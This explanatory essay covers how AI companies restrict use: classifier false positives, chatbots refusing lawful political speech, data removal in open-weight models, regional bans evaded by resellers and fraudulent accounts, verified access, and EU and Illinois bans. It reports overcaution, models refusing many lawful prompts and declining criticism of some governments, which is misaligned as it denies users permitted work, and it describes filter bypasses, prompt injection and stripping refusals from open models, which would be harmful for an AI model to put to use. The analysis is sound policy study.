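*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. The defence could decide a case itself or refer it to a reviewer. If referrals count as blocks, it caught 94.77% of attacks and wrongly blocked 11.70% of harmless items. If only outright denials count, the same run caught 0.80% of attacks and wrongly blocked 1.51% of harmless items. Nearly all the attacks counted as caught were therefore referrals,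 and stopping them depended on reviewers making the right decision.

The defence sent 68.5% of all items to a reviewer. The published rates imply that about 70% of the test items were attacks, which partly explains why the share is so high. On ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, the same system would refer about 10% of items, which would still be ten million a day for the chatbot in the example.

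Reviewers can work more efficiently by looking at accounts instead of single requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests sets off the filter about once, while someone who sends ten harmful requests sets it off nine or ten times. A company that investigated only accounts with five or more flags would leave almost all honest users alone. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect individual violations and has a threat-intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse.

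But counting flags works well only if the filter's mistakes are spread evenly among users. At the rate measured on GPQA, a chemist who asked 100 graduate-level questions would get about 26 flags and look worse than the person with ten harmful requests. Automatic suspension would affect specialists most, for much the same reason it would have punished the car dealers whose ads Facebook misclassified. A reviewer who read the chemist's whole account could probably recognise ordinary research, so flags are a better reason to investigate an account than to close it.

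### Refusals of lawful speech

Experts can agree on the answers to chemistry questions, but people often disagree about whether a model should have refused a request involving political speech. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, avoids part of this problem by testing lawful but controversial speech. It assessed six AI systems in February 2024, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* quotes its finding that most chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. The chatbots would generally argue one side of some disputes but not the other, though the think tank described this evidence as anecdotal.

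Some models had become more open by April 2025, according to The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025), so the 40% figure is out of date. The think tank then extended its tests to eight popular chatbots and ranked six jurisdictions by how well their AI laws protect expression. It had traced many of the 2024 restrictions to overly broad and vague company rules. Better classifiers would not fix such restrictions, because a classifier that applies a vague rule correctly will still block lawful speech.

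The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. For example, Claude would write a pamphlet critical of President Trump or King Charles III but declined to do the same for Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

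A company might reasonably worry that such a pamphlet could endanger a user in Thailand. But the Board sent all its queries from Australia to the ten commercial models, according to AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*. The Board did not determine the cause. The models may have learned official attitudes from their training text, or their developers' safety training may have made them wary of anything that is illegal somewhere.

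An average refusal rate would hide this pattern, and so would a test that mentioned only American politicians. A user who gets one refusal cannot easily tell that the same request about another leader would have succeeded. The Board found the difference by comparing how readily models criticised different governments, and companies could run similar comparisons before each release.

### What one request can't reveal

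Even a larger classifier that knows more chemistry can't tell from the text alone who is asking. Suppose 1,000 people send an identical question about a flaw in hospital software, and 990 of them maintain such software while ten want to attack it. A filter that reads only the question, however good, has to treat them all alike, so it will either wrongly refuse 990 people or wrongly help ten. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Fable 5's classifiers, saying that the same advanced question can help either a security professional or an attacker.

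The veteran's fundraising text raises the same difficulty if a rival group copies it. A company can tell the two senders apart only with facts from outside the message, such as a verified identity or where the donation link leads.

Harmful projects can also consist of requests that would each be acceptable alone. Anthropic's models did worse on simulated influence operations spread over several turns than on single election prompts. They seem to be improving, since Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on a newer multi-turn election test. Within one conversation, the model can use all the earlier messages, but if the work is divided among several accounts or several companies' products, no classifier has access to all of it. Meta had a simpler version of this problem in Hungary, where it treated each copy of a removed ad as a new case.

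None of these checks apply to an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computer. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, explains that the developer cannot recall such a model. Other people can also remove its trained tendency to refuse. A developer that wants to limit misuse therefore has to do most of the work before release.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can leave a dangerous subject out of a model's training data, so that the model has less knowledge for people to misuse, whoever runs it and whatever they ask. Irving, Gal, Biderman and colleagues studied this approach because other safeguards for open-weight models had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. With this approach, someone retraining the model would have to teach it the missing subject rather than just change its habit of refusing.

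Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability kept growing during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced the growth to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

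Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run its own code. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other open-weight models on the same test.

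| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of its hacking skill evidently comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Knowledge of a particular pathogen may be easier to leave out, since few other tasks depend on it.

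Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By that standard the cuts achieved something, because without them K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model and become the strongest hacker among the open models in the table. An attacker who wants the strongest open model for hacking now has no reason to choose Kimi, but can still use DeepSeek's model, so the practical benefit was probably small.

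Data removal is harder to evade by rewording a request than a filter is, because it doesn't depend on judging requests. It is also overbroad, because it withholds the same abilities from a criminal and a hospital's security team. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers in order to repair them, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. An honest user blocked by a filter can appeal, and a company that hosts its own model can restore the missing abilities for people it trusts. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro has neither option, although a well-equipped security team could train the model further.

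Moonshot's figures don't show how much defenders lost. The test measured whether the model could exploit a flaw when given a hint, but defenders mostly need to find flaws without hints and write working fixes. The cuts might have reduced those skills by more or less than the 9.5 points lost on the exploitation test. Attackers and defenders can both use DeepSeek's model instead, so the benefit of the cuts and the harm to defenders both look small. Both would grow if every developer of open models made the same cuts, because attackers and defenders would have fewer alternatives.

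## Can an AI company exclude or admit users by class?

If 1,000 people ask an AI model about a flaw in hospital software, 990 of them may maintain that software and the other ten may be attackers. The company could help the 990 and refuse the ten if it knew which users were which. It would need the same kind of knowledge to turn away everyone under 18, or every firm with a Chinese owner. The request doesn't contain these facts about the user, and the company has four main ways of getting them.

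### Four ways to find out who someone is

Self-declaration is the cheapest way to check age. A sign-up page asks for a date of birth, and the answer reveals little about the user. This method rarely shuts out an adult by mistake, but a 14-year-old can get in by entering an earlier birth year, so it stops only minors who are honest or careless.

Location and payment data are harder to fake. An internet connection usually reveals the user's country, and so does a bank card. Users can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through another country, and can hide their card's country by using a virtual or stolen card. A Shanghai resident with a VPN and a foreign card may look like a Spaniard. Mistakes fall mostly on people away from home, such as a Spaniard on a business trip to Shanghai who looks like a local.

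A company can also ask users for identity documents. Anthropic began doing so in April 2026. Its help page, copied in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), lists the purposes as preventing abuse, enforcing usage policies and complying with the law. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026) reports that the company asks for photo ID and a selfie when it suspects abuse or underage use, but exempts corporate customers and developers who connect their own software to Claude.

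Document checks exclude people who have no passport or don't want to send one to a chatbot company. They also create a collection of ID documents that thieves may want to steal. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to prove their age.

The last method is to infer a user's class from their behaviour, such as what they write about, in which language and at what hours. Users don't have to show a document, but the company has to analyse how they use the product, and it will misjudge people who behave unlike others in their group. The Chinese journalist 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史* ("A Short History of Claude Bans"), describes a user in China who at first wrote to Claude only in English to avoid detection. After more than a year, Anthropic closed his account because its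 system had judged him to be under 18. He was apparently an adult and might have proved it with an identity card, but a Chinese card would have drawn attention to the rule he was breaking by using Claude from China.

### Companies with owners in the wrong country

Anthropic does not sell Claude in mainland China, but Chinese companies had been getting it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. These include any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in one. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described this as the first such limit by an American AI company.

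Anthropic based the ban on what a government could force a company's owner to do. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. Anthropic also feared that these companies would use Claude to build military applications or to improve rival models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

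Ownership can be hard to establish. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Munich. The Chinese company can outvote the other owners at each step, but its economic share of the Munich firm is 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The 50% threshold alone doesn't settle whether the firm is excluded, but the broader wording about control suggests that Anthropic would exclude it. An ordinary sign-up form doesn't collect enough information to reveal this ownership. Making a harmless product, such as booking software for dentists, wouldn't exempt the firm, because the ban depends on who owns it.

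Nationality doesn't determine who may use Claude either. A Chinese citizen living in Paris may use it, but a French citizen living in Beijing may not. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users who passed a check with a Chinese passport later lost their accounts, while others kept theirs. One user lost access after a second review on 12 November. To an outsider, this could be inconsistent enforcement or a correct distinction between people in different places.

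Ant Financial and ByteDance reportedly got around the ownership rule by using overseas subsidiaries, cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, and VPNs, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

### Thousands of accounts, a few requests each

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers.

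The numbers had grown by the autumn. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The published figures for four of the campaigns allow a rough estimate of how active each account was.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
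| Zhipu, over 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, over 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | fewer than 6 |

A person could not type 860 requests a day, but many customers send six, so counting requests would not have exposed Moonshot's accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic instead looks for accounts that share payment methods, timing or technical traces, and tries to connect them to one organisation before acting. Its first attempt to stop Alibaba this way failed, because when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

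All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI has made a similar complaint. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions.

The labs are only some of the resellers' customers. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* argues that American accounts of the problem mistake a much larger grey market for something the labs designed. This market operates openly on sites such as Taobao and Telegram. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other models. When Anthropic introduced identity checks, sellers began to offer accounts they said had already passed.

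Resale makes the remaining rules harder to enforce. Anthropic found one account, created with a random email address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer spent about an hour on a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. An investigator reviewing the whole account would have seen a mix of different people's work, so account review, which helps against divided projects, is much less useful here.

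Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts to train its models, and MiniMax set up a reselling service behind a shell company. A programmer in Chengdu who can't buy Claude officially may therefore supply a Chinese lab with the data that the ban was supposed to keep from it. If Anthropic sold to individuals in China, the labs would still want to copy Claude, but they would have fewer ordinary reseller customers to hide among. They might also find it easier to open accounts.

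The ban does give Anthropic grounds to act in some cases where a content-based rule doesn't. In two other cases, researchers with state support used Claude to redesign toxins, apparently for medicine, although the results could also have served as weapons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through because it was designed to restrict knowledge of established weapons, and these compounds were new. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026 for breaking the regional rule. It didn't have to prove the researchers' intent, which nobody could have determined from their requests. Under the same rule, Anthropic would also have closed the account of a Chinese scientist working on an ordinary painkiller.

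### What 42,000 overturned bans can show

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub the total number of accounts it banned under all its policies in the first half of 2026. The earlier rows below come from Anthropic (2025) and from Anthropic's update for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
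| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold within a year while the success rate of appeals roughly tripled, which suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more users. But the number of overturned bans is a poor measure of how many were mistaken, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in 2026. An honest user may subscribe to another chatbot instead of appealing, and someone with 5,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal every ban.

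Some of the successful appeals were probably false. In August 2024 a Chinese forum published a template for them, in which the writer claims to be an American who needed a VPN during a business trip to China. One user recovered an old account with a letter based on it. 袁 reports that another got his back by writing only "I use it for coding." Enforcement also missed some users. One man kept three accounts even though his computer's clock was set to Shanghai time and Claude's memory contained a note that he was in mainland China.

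Banning customers also costs money. Anthropic estimated in its filing to sell shares to the public that customers it had found in breach of its policies or terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. The estimate covers every kind of breach, and Anthropic doesn't predict in the filing that it will lose all of this revenue. Still, a company that could lose that much has a reason to be slow to find out who its customers are, which is an argument for letting outsiders audit its customer checks.

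### A ban on foreigners that shut out everyone

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received a letter from the US government on 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

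According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter used export-control powers to require Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order covered a German nurse in Ohio and an engineer in Anthropic's offices with an Indian passport, but not an American in Berlin.

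The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Internet addresses and bank cards don't show citizenship, and the company could not collect passports from its customers in an evening. Because it could not limit the ban to the class of users the order covered, it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, and left its other models running.

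The government was concerned about what the model could produce. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's filters, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Nationality is a weak proxy for that danger, since an American criminal could have used the same prompts. An official who feared foreign intelligence services might answer that the worst attackers are mostly abroad, and that a quick, crude order is sensible until someone has measured how serious the weakness in the filters is. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't judge how strong that argument was.

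Anthropic's later tests weaken the case for the order. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get elsewhere. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) thought the order might push users towards open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

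The government allowed some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

A content-based rule settled the dispute. Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks the Amazon technique, and users did not have to prove their nationality, though the classifier produces more false positives in routine programming. But another order restricting access by nationality remains legally possible. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.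 A company with these controls could obey such an order without cutting off Americans, but it would also hold citizenship records for millions of people, most of whom may never be subject to one.

### Teenagers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit. The company cited questions from regulators, and families had sued it over the deaths and self-harm of teenagers who used its service. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

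The rule bans one class of users from one kind of use. It suits harm that builds up over months of conversation, which a filter that checks each message separately may miss. But it also stops a 17-year-old who wants to write a fantasy novel with an invented wizard. A time limit for everyone would have addressed long sessions without an age check, but adults would have objected, and a lonely teenager can become attached in an hour a day.

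OpenAI chose to keep teenage users and treat them differently. In January 2026 it began rolling out a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 based on the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day it is active and other patterns of use. Users classified as under 18 get a version with tighter limits on subjects such as violence, self-harm and sexual role play. Adults misclassified as under 18 can correct the error by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

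The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. Suppose a chatbot has one million users under 18 and nine million adult users, and its model misclassifies 12% of the minors and 3% of the adults. Then 120,000 minors get the adult version, and 270,000 adults get the teenage version and make up nearly a quarter of its users. Under a complete ban on minors, those adults would lose access to the product. Under OpenAI's arrangement, they get a more cautious chatbot until they prove their age, which is a smaller harm, much like the fallback to an older model for Fable 5 users.

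Estimates of age from selfies can also be wrong. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a face, and the most accurate was wrong by about 3.1 years on average on visa photographs. If the errors follow a bell curve around the true age, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years. The table applies that figure to two possible cut-offs.

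| True age | Passes if the estimate must be 18 or over | Passes if the estimate must be 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 21 | 78% | 15% |
| 30 | over 99% | 90% |

The higher cut-off keeps out nearly all 16-year-olds but requires most 21-year-olds to provide an identity document. Real errors are less regular than this, and phone selfies are usually worse than visa photographs. A teenager can also have an older sibling take the face check.

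Little is known about where Character.AI's teenage users went after the ban. The company can count the accounts that become inactive but can't track their owners to other services. They had many alternatives. In a Pew survey taken shortly before the ban was announced, 59% of American teenagers said they used ChatGPT and 9% said they used Character.AI. Some may have moved to a product with better protection, some to one with none, and some may have stopped using chatbots. Teenage use of Character.AI would fall in all three cases, so a fall can't show that the ban made teenagers safer.

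### Letting people in

Verified access loosens a filter for a class of users instead of tightening it. The calculation for a filter applied only to identified campaigns also works here, with the sign reversed.

OpenAI's programme for cyber defence, which began in February 2026, works in roughly these steps:

1. A security professional proves her identity, or her employer requests access for a whole team.
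2. OpenAI marks the account as trusted.
3. When she asks about a flaw in hospital software, safeguards that might have refused or diverted a stranger's question let hers through.
4. OpenAI continues to monitor the account, and the usage policy still forbids her to deploy malware or test systems without permission.

Researchers who need a still more permissive model have to apply separately. Anthropic's Glasswing partners instead get a different version of the model, which helps them a lot because Fable 5's classifiers are very cautious.

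If 800 of the 990 maintainers in the earlier example get verified, along with one of the ten attackers, the share of attackers falls from one in 100 among all users to one in 801 among verified users. A company that considers helping an attacker 500 times as bad as refusing a maintainer should refuse any group in which more than one person in 501 is an attacker. It would have refused all 1,000 people before verification, but can now help the 801 who were verified. If a second attacker also got verified, the share would be one in 401, and the company should refuse the verified group too.

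The 190 maintainers without verification still get nothing. They are likely to be freelancers, students, volunteers who maintain free software, and staff at small hospitals where nobody has time to apply. A company chooses partners it already knows or can look up, so large organisations have an advantage. Anthropic announced an expansion of Glasswing that added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, but these are a tiny share of the organisations with software to defend. Nationality also matters. When American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June, many of the foreign partners were still waiting.

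For biology, Anthropic argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities, since a classifier can't reliably identify what an expert intends. OpenAI had already set up special access for life-science institutions in 2025, and considers an applicant's safety and security controls as well as the planned use. The argument against relying on classifiers alone is convincing. But the researchers who redesigned toxins seem to have been real scientists on public programmes, and would have passed a credential check. To exclude them, Anthropic would have to decide which institutions and governments it trusts. Verified access would then depend on a country rule, which would exclude a harmless laboratory in an untrusted country no matter what it could prove.

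Little is known about how well closed programmes work. In its September report Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, while seven Chinese labs had tried to distil models that anyone could buy. A closed programme should have this effect, but the report covers only attempts that Anthropic noticed. The nearest figures on benefits concern flaws that Anthropic has tracked, and they don't isolate what verified users contributed. EconoTimes reports that a dashboard listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in November 2026, of which 6,009 were confirmed as valid, and that a separate ledger marked 5,087 as disclosed and 217 as fixed. These figures suggest that finding flaws is no longer the slow part of the work, so better access to a model may do little for a team that can't repair software quickly.

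A trusted class can also grow very large. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. If one in 10,000 of them had meant harm, five such people would have been using the models without these classifiers. Anthropic also had to trust the outside vendors that vetted the contractors.

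### Who has to prove what

A company that excludes a class of users has to find the people in that class, who want to stay hidden and keep their access until the company finds them. People who seek verified access don't get it until they prove they qualify, so they are willing to collect the evidence, and the company only has to check it. Google's checks on advertisers relied on a similar willingness, because a business that wants to sell shoes will identify itself. That willingness lasts only while proof brings a benefit, which is why La Croix gave up its certification with Meta.

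Bans and admission requirements also produce different errors. If a company fails to recognise a banned user, that person gets access and will keep quiet about it. If it fails to recognise a qualified user, it wrongly refuses someone who will usually complain and supply another document.

But some people will fake credentials to get these privileges. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited the routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened the checks on all three. A good forgery may cost more than a student discount is worth, but access to the strongest hacking model on the market could be worth many times that cost. Verification therefore has to get stricter as the privilege gets more valuable, which shuts out more of the freelancers and small hospitals.

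Someone who steals a customer's access key doesn't need to forge an identity. According to Anthropic, criminals who broke into one company's software suppliers in 2026 stole keys to its AI accounts and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have looked like those of a paying customer whose identity nobody had reason to doubt. An AI company can ask for a fresh selfie before each sensitive task, but security teams run much of their work through software at night, when nobody is there to take one.

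## What happens when a law or contract bans a use of AI outright?

A law can ban a use of AI for every supplier in a country, so nobody there can lawfully get round it by switching to another company's chatbot. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, but it can rule out uses that the law allows. Most of these bans have conditions, even though politicians often call them outright, so someone has to look at individual cases to decide whether the conditions apply.

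### Eight prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025. The table gives the main limits on each ban.

| Practice | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | It must aim to distort their behaviour or have that effect, and cause significant harm or be likely to |
| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Same conditions |
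| Social scoring | The score must lead to bad treatment that is disproportionate or belongs to an unrelated context |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building facial recognition databases from scraped images | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are exempt |
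| Sorting people by race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets is exempt |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three kinds of police work are exempt |

Suppose a lender's chatbot invents a deadline to rush a customer into a loan. Under this content-based rule, a regulator would have to prove that the technique was manipulative or deceptive, that it impaired the customer's ability to make an informed decision, that she would not otherwise have taken the loan, and that significant harm followed or was likely. The regulator would not have to prove that the lender intended this effect on the customer.

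The ban on inferring emotions is much closer to a category ban. An employer may not use software to tell whether call-centre staff sound bored, even if the software is accurate and nobody loses a bonus as a result. The ban is also oddly narrow, because its wording seems to let the same employer analyse customers' voices.

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal study, divides the Act's bans into absolute and relative ones. The ban on live facial recognition is relative, since police may still use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. Their country must first pass a law allowing this. The police force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission from a court or an independent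 authority. In an emergency, it can start without permission but must apply within 24 hours, and it must stop and delete the results if permission is refused.

These conditions produce applications, notices and annual reports, so outsiders can learn something about lawful use, but much less about a force that ignores the ban and files nothing. Meta's ad library has the same weakness, since it holds the most information about advertisers who declared themselves.

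Article 5 also does little to protect people outside Europe. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems the EU prohibits.

Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The penalties started to apply in August 2025, six months after the bans. No fine under Article 5 seems to have become public since then, and the best-known investigations of AI-generated images relied on other laws.

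### Apps that undress people

Early in 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission, Ireland's data protection authority and two British regulators opened investigations into such images. None of the eight practices banned by Article 5 of the EU AI Act clearly covered making them.

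In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

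In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, called the law an "outright ban" on nudification apps. He was right about apps sold for making nude images of people without their consent. But a company that offers a general image generator breaks the law only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical changes, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them.

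The next table applies the rules to four invented cases. No regulator has ruled on them.

| Case | Does the new ban apply? |
|---|---|
| An app that undresses strangers from their holiday photos | Yes |
| A general image generator that does so on request and has no real filter | Yes |
| A generator with up-to-date safeguards that a studio deliberately gets past | Probably not to the generator's maker, but yes to the studio |
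| A realistic fake photo of a colleague in a bikini | No, if it reveals no intimate parts |

The bikini photo could humiliate the colleague nearly as much as a nude. But lawmakers wanted to allow virtual swimwear try-ons at clothes shops and the work of artists and doctors. They chose a rule that a reviewer can apply by looking at the picture. Consent is harder to check, because a picture looks the same with or without it. A company that sells a tool for making intimate images therefore has to collect proof that the person in them agreed, which works like verified access.

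Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Suppose a generator receives 10,000 requests a day for nudes of real people and blocks 99% of them. It still produces 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether this is good enough, much as they decide whether a speed is "excessive".

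Any regulator, journalist or rival can find out in an afternoon whether an image generator will undress a photograph of a consenting volunteer. The regulation permits authorities and testers to generate even illegal material when they check a system. Few of the rules on political speech are as easy to check from outside.

Open-weight models are a harder case. Their developers can point out that a user had to retrain the model to remove its safeguards. But a few dozen steps of retraining are often enough, and the regulation doesn't specify whether such a small change counts as significant.

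The EU's AI Office enforces the ban for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems inside the largest platforms, with some exceptions. National authorities handle most of the rest. In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times. Belgium had picked a likely regulator, but its parliament had not scheduled a vote on the law that would appoint it.

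The gap probably matters little for Grok, which the AI Office can supervise. It matters more for a small app built on a downloaded model and advertised to teenagers. The Act's duties on users also don't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a pupil who uses such an app to make a fake nude of a classmate is a matter for criminal law.

### Illinois bans AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois became one of the first American states to ban AI therapy. The law professor Sara Gerke explained in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke* that chatbots were available cheaply and at all hours as virtual therapists, but nobody had vetted them as the state vets human therapists. The Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots* describes a test in which Jared Moore of Stanford told several chatbots that he had just lost his job and asked which New York bridges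 were taller than 25 metres, and some of them listed bridges.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Nobody may offer or advertise these services to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

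Licensed therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, handle billing and keep notes, but they need the client's written consent if AI records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically, decide on treatment by itself or detect emotions. They may use a treatment plan drafted by AI if they have reviewed and approved it. The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so it is unclear whether these limits apply to psychiatrists.

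The word "improve" could make the ban very wide. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, asked whether the ban covers meditation apps, mood-tracking diaries, or a general chatbot that answers a sad user kindly. The self-help exemption probably protects a meditation app with a fixed set of recordings. ChatGPT is a harder case because it isn't advertised as a therapist, but many people use it as one.

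Ash, which calls itself the first AI designed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois within days of the ban. It was the first company known to have left, and it had been open about what its product was for. A company that sells the same chatbot as a "wellness companion" is more likely to be able to stay, at least until someone complains. Meta's ad ban in France similarly hit newspapers that had registered as political advertisers. A distressed person in Illinois can still use a general chatbot, which may not handle a question about bridges any better than Ash would have.

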